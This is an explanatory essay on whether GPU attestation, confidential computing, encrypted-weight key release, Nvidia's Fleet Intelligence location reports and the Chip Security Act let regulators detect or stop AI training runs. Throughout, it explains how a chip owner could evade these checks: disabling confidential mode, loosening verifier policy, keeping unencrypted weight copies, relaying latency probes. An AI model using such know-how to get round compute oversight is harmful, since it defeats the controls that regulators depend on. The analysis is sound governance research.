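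This evidence is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote the document. Asad and his co-authors stress that a measurement identifies software without showing how it behaves, so the CPU will correctly measure an image that contains a back door. The verifier has to know in advance which hash belongs to trustworthy software. To work that out, someone must be able to rebuild the software from its source and get exactly the same bytes. Even a single timestamp left in a file would change the hash.

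The CPU's signature can also fail. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first generation of these chips. An attacker with that secret could forge attestation reports from the affected chips.

Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPUs' evidence to Nvidia and combines the results in one token. One request covers at most eight GPUs, so the lab would need 1,250 requests for its 10,000. The relying party also has to read the token's details. In Intel's sample, the GPUs pass, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. The service issued the token anyway. In another sample, one GPU passes and a second fails because of mismatched firmware versions. Intel lets the relying party decide whether to take the failed GPU out of service.

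### Why the lab has to agree

A regulator can't collect this evidence without the lab's help. The lab has to run its work in a CVM, and the request for the CPU's report has to come from inside that CVM. The lab must also let someone inspect its software closely enough to connect the hash to a program whose behavior they understand. A lab with something to hide could refuse any of these steps, and an honest lab might refuse the inspection to protect its trade secrets.

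*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed verification of workloads is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". It identifies the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation. Blackwell's eight-GPU mode, which Nvidia described in August 2025, had already eased that limitation within a single server, but a large training run can span more than a thousand servers.

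Evidence about finished models is easier to produce, since one server can be enough to run them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a third party could confirm that a particular output came from a particular model in a particular TEE. It also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents offering confidential inference, and that Google sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer it through the Gemini API. If a regulator required confidential inference within two to three years, the companies could comply by adapting existing systems. The law would have to enforce such a rule, because a company that ignored it could still use its GPUs as before.

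### When no report comes

Suppose the regulator asks for a report from each of the 10,000 GPUs, and some send nothing or fail the check. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide lists dozens of errors, many with innocent causes. Confidential mode may be off, the driver may be out of date, the network may be down, or the request may have timed out. Nvidia also announced that from August 15, 2025 it would limit the rate of requests from users without an access key. Intel's combined service normally issues no token when Nvidia's service is unavailable.

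Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the fuses and therefore the measurements. Nvidia warns in an advisory that these GPUs can fail attestation under older drivers, even though nobody has tampered with them.

A missing report can also mean that the operator is hiding something, because the operator controls the host and can use it to block the report. A missing report is stronger evidence of this when the law requires a response and honest operators rarely fail to give one. Say that 100 of the 10,000 GPUs are working on a forbidden run and never respond. If attestation is voluntary and half of the other 9,900 don't respond either, 5,050 GPUs are unresponsive, and only about 2% of them are on the forbidden run. If the law requires a response and just 1% of the other 9,900 fail to give one, only 199 GPUs are unresponsive, which is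 few enough for inspectors to visit, and about half of them are on the forbidden run.

However, a clever operator would let the 100 GPUs respond, and they would pass because the attestation report doesn't cover what they compute.

To show that no forbidden run took place, a lab would have to account for all of its computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work on chips with a special added processor. The lab would present a receipt for every workload, and the receipts, together with chips verified as idle, would have to add up to the data center's full capacity. If receipts covered only 99% of the capacity of the 10,000 GPUs, Gloria Z calculates that the remaining 1% could reach the strict treaty threshold in under four months.

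Even complete receipts from one data center would give a regulator no information about another that it doesn't know exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies undeclared clusters as a gap that certificates from declared chips can't close. A verifier can't send a nonce to a chip it doesn't know about. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation requires data-center hardware, so the company's consumer cards couldn't reply even if a verifier knew about them.

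### Who acts on the result

In the last of the 30 steps Nertney describes, the relying party applies its own policy and either allows the GPU to communicate or blocks it. The lab has a real choice here because it can withhold the key to its model.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode, the GPU may run CUDA programs only after attestation succeeds. But according to Gu and colleagues, the user, from inside the CVM, chooses whether to switch the GPU to its ready state after it passes. The requirement therefore protects tenants from sending work by mistake to a GPU that fails attestation. It doesn't restrain an owner, who can turn confidential mode off and run the same programs without attestation.

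If a GPU is revoked, Nvidia's troubleshooting guide only recommends that the user stop using it and get a replacement. If the owner ignores this advice, cautious tenants will avoid the GPU, but the owner can still train their own models on it.

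## Can an outsider use these features to refuse a run?

Suppose the lab owns its 10,000 GPUs and runs them in its own building. It keeps its model's weights unencrypted on its own disks and has started a large run to train the model further. An outside authority wants to stop the run, and suppose Nvidia will do whatever the authority asks with the attestation service and the certificates. The GPUs will still keep computing, whether the authority has Nvidia refuse their attestation, has Nvidia revoke their certificates, or demands that the lab use confidential mode.

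### Refusing the attestation token

The authority first gets Nvidia's service to stop issuing passing tokens for these GPUs. This doesn't affect the run, because the GPUs never receive the tokens, and with confidential mode off, the lab has no reason to request them.

The lab might use confidential mode itself, for instance to protect the weights from hackers who break into its servers. Even then it doesn't need Nvidia's token, because it can run the verifier itself, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains. If Nvidia also withheld the reference values and revocation data that this verifier uses, the lab could require fewer checks. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, tells developers that they decide which results count as a pass. His full list has 28 checks, but his sample policy requires only two: that there is an Nvidia GPU, and that it has produced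 a report.

### Revoking the certificates

Suppose Nvidia then revokes the certificates of all 10,000 GPUs. Verifiers will reject the GPUs' attestation reports, but the GPUs never check the revocation service, so a revoked GPU that restarts will still load its signed firmware and continue training.

Whoever runs the verifier can also adjust how strict it is. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, the default rules require a revocation status of "good", but a setting lets the user accept driver and firmware certificates that Nvidia has placed on hold. Nvidia uses this status for early-access software.

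Revocation could drive away a cloud company's tenants, but the lab doesn't rent out its GPUs. If the lab had been willing to send reports, revocation would leave the authority knowing less about the GPUs than before, because a standard verifier would now reject every report.

### Demanding confidential mode

The authority then orders the lab to turn on confidential mode. The authority can't do this itself, because the command must come from someone with administrator rights on the host or from the server's management controller. Nertney describes a short script that lets the administrator select a GPU, set its mode to "on", "off" or "devtools" (the developer mode) and reset it. The administrator can later use the same script to turn confidential mode off. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU can keep the mode setting in a small memory chip attached to it and apply it at the next reset.

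An administrator can set a default mode for a whole cluster of servers and override it on any one of them. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how. If the lab has 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, it could leave confidential mode on in 1,237 of its 1,250 servers and turn it off in the other 13, which would give it 104 GPUs for work it didn't want to attest.

The owner loses no computing power by turning confidential computing off. Nertney describes the "off" setting as standard operation for the H100, with none of the encryption or firewalls active.

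The lab could also obey, start a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on each server, attest its own GPUs to itself and carry on with the same run. The authority could still go to court or have the electricity cut off, but neither requires confidential computing.

### Who gives the GPU its go-ahead?

Nertney explains that a GPU in confidential mode accepts no work until someone inside the CVM puts it into the ready state, a safeguard against accidental use.

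Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* explains how customers give this permission. After each reboot, the customer runs a command in the virtual machine to set the GPU's ready state to 1. The command contains no token or signature from a verifier, so a customer who skipped attestation could run it too.

The customer can also withdraw the permission by setting the ready state back to 0. An operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) warns against doing this after attestation, because the driver then fails to load and the customer has to reset the virtual machine. The ready state can therefore keep a GPU from working, as the authority wants, but only the tenant's software inside the CVM can change it. Even a cloud company that rents GPUs to the lab can't set it, and a lab that owns its GPUs is its own tenant, so it gives itself permission.

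Some setups automate this step, which could give an outsider a role. NVIDIA's *Early Access* describes software for confidential containers, a way of packaging programs to run in a TEE. In this software, an attestation agent puts the GPU into the ready state as part of remote attestation. If the authority ran the remote verifier and refused to approve the GPU, an unmodified agent would not make the GPU ready. However, the lab chooses the software in its own CVM, so it could remove the agent or type the command by hand. Preventing this would require firmware that makes the GPU check for an outsider's signature before becoming ready, and only Nvidia can sign such firmware.

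### Withholding a decryption key

Suppose instead that the company still owns the 10,000 GPUs, but the weights belong to someone else, who has sent them encrypted and kept the key. The company has full control of its chips but can't run this model unless the key holder agrees. The key holder can agree to release the key only to an attested environment, from which the company can't copy it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for this kind of key release. The key holder uses a key management service, a program that stores keys and decrypts things for approved requesters without ever handing over its own keys. In the common variant with two layers of keys, the exchange goes as follows:

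1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can now sit on ordinary storage, even on the chip owner's disks.
2. The chip owner starts a TEE with a program that can load and run models. This program contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it. Because the TEE can't reach the network directly, software on the host relays its messages to the service over an encrypted channel.
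3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the service an attestation document that includes the public key, along with the encrypted data key.
4. The service checks the document. If the document shows an approved program in a genuine TEE, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the data key with its temporary private key, and then decrypts the weights.

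The attestation document has to include the temporary public key. If the program sent that key separately, the host could replace it with its own and read the data key sent back.

On a machine with Nvidia GPUs, the service also needs to know that the GPUs are genuine and connected to that CVM. Otherwise a chip owner could combine a good report from one server with GPUs in another. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a format for a single result covering an Intel CVM and its Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, so that a service can verify that all the parts belong together before it releases a key.

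If the service refuses in step 4, the company has only ciphertext. The key holder can therefore veto the run even though the company owns the hardware and operates the host.

AI companies want such a veto for commercial reasons, because it lets them install a proprietary model in a customer's data center without revealing it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for planning such installations, lists a "key-release authority" among the responsible parties. In the version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, NVIDIA specifies that the model is encrypted and that administrators cannot log in to the running workload. The key service logs attestations but not the customer's data.

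### Could a regulator hold the key?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic have the model's owner in mind as the key holder. A regulator could take its place if the model's owner gave up its own copy of the key. Whether that produces a real veto depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places from the point of view of a company that fears theft, and an outside authority would rank them differently:

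| Where the key service runs | Protection against theft | Use to an outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| In the model owner's account at the cloud company that runs the model | Convenient, but anyone who takes over the account can change the policy and decrypt the weights | Little, because the model's owner can change the policy too |
| On a separate machine, which the key holder controls | Cloud administrators can't change the policy, but the key holder has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly | Good, if the authority controls the machine |
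| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Strongest, because the key never leaves the TEE | None, unless the program in the TEE also asks for the authority's approval |

Keeping keys inside the TEE can therefore give the best protection against theft while leaving an outsider least able to veto a run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the think tank RAND that calls for this arrangement at its two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside then holds a key they could withhold to block a run. A regulator that wanted both theft protection and a veto would have to approve a program that keeps the key inside the TEE but also waits for signed permission.

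For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to load the weights. They propose this as a defense against theft, but it would also suit a regulator, whose staff would have to connect the service for each approved start. The service's log would record each decryption of a model's key.

### Leasing a model to someone you don't trust

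The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working prototype in which the key holder also keeps some control after the model starts. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, built the prototype with Mithril Security, a startup that specializes in TEEs. An "AI custodian" has a powerful model that an "AI borrower" wants to run on its own machines, but the custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

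The prototype packages the model in an Intel TEE on the borrower's machine. It is meant to stop the borrower from reading the weights, and to give the custodian reliable figures on how much the borrower uses the model and an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way, without being able to see the allies' data.

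Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* presents the project as showing that governance policies "can be enforced with cryptographic guarantees". That is true only of the leased model. The off-switch stops the program in the TEE, but the borrower can still use the machine for anything else.

The prototype was also far from ready for frontier AI. It ran on CPUs, which are too slow for large models. The Future of Life Institute says it would also need protection against certain hardware attacks before anyone could deploy it. Nvidia's confidential GPUs have since removed much of the speed problem. The hardware attacks matter more here than in the cloud because the borrower has the machine in its own building.

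### What a withheld key can't stop

The authority can block the use of a particular model, and further training that starts from it, by refusing to release the key that protects its weights. The company can still load a different model, such as one whose weights anyone can download. If it has its own code and data, it can also train a new model from scratch. That training starts with random numbers, so there are no existing weights for the authority to withhold.

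The veto also fails once anyone has the weights in readable form, as the lab did in the original case. The lab could agree to encrypt them and give the authority the only key, but the authority would have to trust that the lab had kept no unencrypted copy. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive. An inspector would have to search for that drive without knowing whether it existed.

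Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two ways to avoid leaving such copies when a company wants to lock even itself out of its model. The company can train on well-guarded ordinary servers, encrypt the weights, and then destroy the unencrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a best-effort approach, and an outsider would have to take the company's word that the copies were destroyed. Or the company can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE, so that a readable copy never exists outside it. This gives an outsider better evidence, but the company has to set it up before training starts, so the authority can't impose it on an existing model.

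Even then, the program inside the TEE can read the weights, and a faulty or malicious program could leak them. The authority therefore has to inspect the program's source code, rebuild it and compare the hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if one party controls the build, the others can't rule out that it has added a hidden function. The borrower might also reconstruct the model by studying its answers, which encryption doesn't prevent.

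The authority would also have difficulty stopping a run it had already approved. By then the TEE has the data key and the weights in its memory. The authority can tell its service to refuse all future requests, but the program does not need to make another request until it restarts. An owner who avoided restarts could keep the model running for a long time.

The program has to stop by itself unless it keeps receiving new permission, because the owner controls the network and could block a command to stop. The program could, for instance, erase the weights after 24 hours if the service had not renewed its key. A refusal would then take effect within a day, whereas with monthly renewal the owner might have almost a month of use left. But a shorter period makes it more likely that an outage at the key service will outlast the renewal period and cut off every approved user. The program would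 also need a clock that the host couldn't falsify, or it could count the tokens it had produced instead.

Renewal also works only because the authority approved a program that erases its weights when permission isn't renewed. The GPU doesn't enforce this, and its owner can use it for other work once the weights are erased.

### Could a law close the gap?

All of this assumes the owner is free to turn confidential mode off, keep copies and choose its own software. If a law or contract forbade these things, attestation might be enough in practice, even though the chip itself would not block any run.

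Imagine a law that requires every owner of AI chips to keep them in confidential mode and run only programs a regulator has approved. The law allows large models to exist in readable form only inside those programs, from the first day of training, and the regulator renews the programs' keys every day. If the regulator refuses to renew a key, the approved program stops. An owner who wants to continue must turn off confidential mode or load another program, and its chips will then fail to send the reports the law requires. The regulator learns of the violation quickly and can impose fines, seize equipment or prosecute managers.

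No country appears to have such a law, but it would suit the industry fairly well because the few large companies that own most of the chips have a lot to lose in court and could shut down a tenant's machines on a regulator's order. A contract could do something similar. A chip seller might require confidential mode as a condition of sale and refuse to supply the next generation of chips to a buyer that stopped sending reports. A lab that leases out its model could likewise withhold newer versions.

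Gloria Z points out that Apple, WhatsApp and Google have already built services that process users' AI requests inside TEEs, because customers will pay for privacy. An inspector could verify such a service much as a user's app does. If the operator built safety filters and usage logs into the approved program, the inspector could also confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that they were running. If every chip in a data center had to attest to such a program, she writes, a regulator might be able to account for the whole site.

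Gloria Z explains that this isn't yet enough, because an attestation report covers only one CVM and the host can start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. The approved program can't detect the second CVM because the two are isolated from each other. A legal duty to attest therefore works only if the regulator can also show that the reports account for all of the computing. She suggests surprise checks. For example, an inspector could demand a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights, and a GPU with something else in its memory couldn't finish it in time. Measurements of electricity use and network traffic could reveal other discrepancies. But she lists this accounting among the problems for which nobody has a settled design.

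Confidential mode would also have to be practical for the work the law is meant to control. Large training runs would suffer most because, according to NVIDIA's 2025 guide, the mode still doesn't support direct transfers between GPUs and the network card. Lawmakers might respond by exempting training. The law would then apply mainly to running finished models, and the lab in the original case could legally continue its run.

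The legal approach also needs reports that the owner can't forge and TEEs that the owner can't break into. Cloud customers can often assume both because the cloud company's reputation depends on them. A regulator investigating the owner has less reason to assume either. The reports also won't reveal a data center that the owner has hidden.

Gloria Z thinks it is unrealistic to expect governments to force auditing on such a valuable industry, especially at short notice, and puts more hope in commercial demand. But commercial demand produces systems that are good enough for customers, and she concedes that companies gain little by defending against a state determined to cheat.

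Finally, the regulator has to act before the run is over. At the speed that Gloria Z assumes for each GPU, all 10,000 would reach the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The regulator would have to notice a missing report and get the run shut down within that time, and few courts work that fast. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost four months, long enough for a regulator to notice the missing reports, get an order and send someone to enforce it. For runs of that size, attestation backed by law could be enough against a company that obeys court orders, but not against a government that controls the courts or a group trying to seize power.

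## Do chip location reports let anyone stop a chip?

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States must use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. It lets operators show which GPUs they have and where they are when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, audits them. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which probably makes it the largest use so far of GPU attestation for an outside authority. Its reports can help officials find smuggled chips, but nobody can use the tool to switch a chip off.

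### What the operator installs

Fleet Intelligence has two parts: a small program on each server, called the agent, and an Nvidia cloud service that receives the agent's data. The operator installs the agent like any other Linux software. The agent continuously sends readings on power, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is. The operator sees its GPUs on a dashboard, grouped by the site where it enrolled them.

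Nvidia offers the service for free and presents it mainly as a maintenance tool, since one overheating GPU or faulty connection can slow a large job. Export officials are more interested in its integrity check. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects a signed attestation report from each GPU and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia supports this check on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, even though Hopper's H100 can sign attestation reports. For a Hopper GPU, an official using the tool must rely on the agent's report. The agent runs on a host the operator controls, and its code is public, so a dishonest operator could write a version that reports GPUs the operator no longer has.

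The other readings have the same weakness, because Nvidia describes a GPU signature only for the integrity evidence. Reliable readings could help a regulator detect large training runs. If 10,000 GPUs in one place run near full power for two months, somebody is probably training a large model, and Nvidia's attestation tokens contain no comparable information. But an operator that wanted to hide the run could falsify the readings, and even accurate readings wouldn't identify the model.

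### How a delay becomes a distance

The GPU's signature identifies the chip but doesn't reveal its location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server telemetry and communications latency, the delay before a reply arrives. Nvidia's announcements don't explain how the location is calculated, but the general method is simple.

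The researcher Erich Grunewald describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so:

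greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose a neocloud says its GPUs are in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fiber would take over 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out the mainland. Even if the signal travelled by radio, at about 300 km per millisecond, a GPU that replied in 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 km away, still well short of the mainland.

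An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Honest replies can also be slow, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so a slow reply proves very little. If an honest GPU in Malaysia took 40 milliseconds to respond, an official couldn't rule out that it was in Shanghai.

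The method also depends on the GPU signing its reply during the timed exchange. If the tool timed an ordinary message from the agent and checked the GPU's signature separately, a smuggler could leave a cheap server in Malaysia to answer the timed messages and forward the signature requests to the GPU in China. The extra 50 milliseconds wouldn't matter because the signature check wouldn't be timed. Nvidia hasn't said whether Fleet Intelligence combines the two steps.

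Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check because they are where their owners say they are.

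### From an option to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for operators who wanted to keep their GPUs healthy. The service was still optional when Nvidia later made it generally available. It became compulsory for foreign neoclouds the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider package of measures departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

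The requirement still leaves out most of the world's AI computing. OpenAI alone uses many times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. The requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds, so the lab in the earlier example, which doesn't rent out its GPUs, wouldn't have to install anything.

Nvidia also announced no new power over the GPUs when it made the tool compulsory. In December 2025 it wrote that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", which rules out disabling a GPU. It added that its GPUs have no kill switches, which it opposes. Adding a shutdown command to the agent would achieve little, since an operator that can install the agent can also remove it.

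### What an owner loses by refusing

If a neocloud in Malaysia that owns 10,000 Blackwell GPUs removed the agent from all its servers, Nvidia's service would stop receiving integrity checks from them within a day. Nvidia's paragraph on the requirement doesn't mention a penalty, so the consequences would depend on the sales contract and on what officials decided to do.

Nvidia could refuse to sell the neocloud the next generation of chips, and might be able to sue if the contract required the tool. BIS could send auditors, and if they found that GPUs had gone to China, prosecutors could bring charges. Some tenants would probably leave. But the neocloud would keep all 10,000 GPUs, and they would work as before.

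A company that expects to buy from Nvidia for years has good reason to comply. The threat is much weaker against someone who needs only one shipment. The smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia, for instance, used a shell company that could disappear afterwards. With daily checks, the chips bound for China would have missed a report about a day after someone unplugged them, which might have given investigators time to intercept the shipment or warn the reseller. But missed reports would not have stopped the chips from running once they were in China.

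Researchers understood this limit before Nvidia built its tool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommended using location data to help regulators focus their investigations and find missing chips. It explained that remotely locking or slowing a chip would have to wait for separate mechanisms on the chip.

The US government also uses the law to deal with remote users. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued interim rules in November 2026 to keep certain foreign actors from using advanced American computing power. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits. This risk gives a cloud company a reason to refuse such clients, but its GPUs will still run the workloads of any it accepts.

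### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Before exporting AI chips, makers would have to include technology that verifies the chips' location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes at length. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose timed signals from landmark servers, but it could also settle for periodic audits or a company's own declaration.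 (The bill's supporters and critics sometimes call such a declaration an "attestation", though it need not involve any cryptography.)

BIS must receive a report if the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be or if there are signs of tampering. The quoted provisions don't require the chip to stop. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip's functions without due process and postponing harsher measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

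Under the bill's March 2026 text, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, they might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects to these deadlines. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The case of the smuggler in Malaysia suggests that this is a real danger.

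The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, raised a more basic objection in March 2026, when it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers similar complaints from trade associations by saying that prototypes already work on the H100. It also calls the associations' position a catch-22, because they want proof that the technology works worldwide before the law requires anyone to deploy it.

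In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." His account undercuts the association, but the representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers less than three weeks later, which makes his account easier to believe. The association could fairly reply that collecting reports from cooperative customers is much easier than catching determined smugglers.

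The bill's prospects have improved quickly. In July 2026, Senate leaders were preparing to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3, Scott gave the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but the measures will probably become law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

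Scott announced his support shortly before Huang testified. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang conceded to the committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Scott wanted to see the door to China "slammed shut". The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two companion bills, comes closest to doing that because it bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban applies before delivery, when a chip can still be withheld, while the Chip Security Act gives officials information after delivery.

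### How much are the reports worth?

The most thorough independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It compares ways of verifying a chip's location on four criteria: whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and how easily officials can repeat the check. Timed signals and physical inspections did best, ahead of video inspections, mailing chips in for examination, and inventory software. Timed signals cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, but inspectors are still needed to follow up on suspicious results.

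CSET concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings, which it thinks the debate has neglected. This seems fair, since the system gives strong evidence when a chip responds to location checks but ambiguous evidence when it doesn't.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen also recommend making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Whichever body is chosen, they say the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results should belong to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. By contrast, Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself, so it checks its own customers and may no longer be able to sell to those it reports.

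### Requiring a license to operate

Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill than the Chip Security Act. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. Reuters had reported in early May 2025 that he was planning a bill to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper license under export controls, but the Chip Security Act took up only the tracking.

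| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | If a chip fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced for neoclouds outside the US | Nvidia or BIS can investigate, and the chip keeps working |
| Chip Security Act | Expected in the annual defense bill | BIS receives a report, and the chip keeps working |
| Foster's operating-license bill | Planned for 2027 | The chip can't connect or, in his 2025 version, start up |

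The new bill's effect depends largely on what "connect" means. If a chip without a license merely couldn't reach Nvidia's services or the public internet, an owner could still link 10,000 GPUs on a private network and train a model there. A rule that kept the chip from starting would bind even a smuggler who never intended to buy another one.

An export license also covers less than a regulator of training runs would need to control, since it only permits a certain buyer to have certain chips in a certain place. An American lab that bought its GPUs legally would presumably get its operating license easily, and could then use them for a forbidden run. To prevent that, the operating license would have to cover a limited amount of computing or expire quickly, so that the lab had to seek permission again during the run.

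## What changes when the chip's owner is the adversary?

Foster's operating license would have to work even when the person who has the chip tries to defeat it. Nvidia designed its confidential computing features to stop a different attacker, the cloud company that might spy on its tenant. Chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out, while hardware that enforces rules on AI has to resist possible attacks by the users themselves.

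The table compares the two threat models. In the first, the lab rents 10,000 GPUs and wants to keep its model secret. In the second, the lab owns the GPUs, and a regulator wants them to work only with its permission.

| | Confidential computing for a tenant | Outside authorization of an owner |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The tenant's code, data and model weights | The rule that the chip works only with permission |
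| From whom | The operator, and anyone who takes over the host | The owner and its staff, possibly an entire state |
| Who has the chip, and for how long | The operator has it throughout, but the tenant's secrets are on it only during the rental | The owner has it for its whole working life |
| What happens when a check fails | The tenant withholds its key, and the chip can do other work | The chip stops working |
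| Who gains from a break | Whoever wants the tenant's secrets | The owner, who can then run anything |

### Denial of service as an attack and as the protection

A cloud company can always cut off its tenant by unplugging the server. The tenant loses time and perhaps some unsaved work, but its secrets stay safe and it can rent machines elsewhere. Nvidia leaves this kind of attack, called denial of service, out of its threat model. So does other work built on its chips, such as *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for attesting to the properties of AI models on the H100.

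The regulator's goal is to deny service to the owner, so the chip must stop computing even though the owner bought it, supplies its electricity and wants it to continue. The owner can unplug the chip, but that stops the computation too. The owner can also block messages between the chip and the regulator. Blocking them may hide a violation if the chip only sends reports, but a chip that needs permission to run will stop if none arrives.

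A mechanism that can stop a forbidden run can also stop a legitimate one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a lock built into the chip's circuits and sets two goals for it. The lock must prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and it must keep anyone from using it to block legitimate work, steal data or alter results.

### What the chip does when nobody answers

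A system fails open if it keeps working when a check fails, and fails closed if it stops. The location checks described above fail open, because a chip that doesn't respond keeps computing.

In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until the tenant's software marks it as ready. But the chip's owner can avoid this check by turning off the whole mode. As long as the chip works with its security features off, those features can't restrain its owner, however good the cryptography is.

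Secure boot is stricter, since a GPU won't run firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature, even if its owner wants it to. Chip makers can therefore sell hardware with a check that fails closed. This particular check places little burden on honest owners because Nvidia's firmware always passes and nothing needs renewing.

The regulator also can't rely on switching a chip off remotely because, as Petrie notes, the chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. The chips he proposes therefore start up with a usage allowance of zero. A valid license adds to the allowance, each operation subtracts from it, and the chip halts when nothing is left. If the chip instead received a day's allowance at every start, its owner could restart it daily and never need a license.

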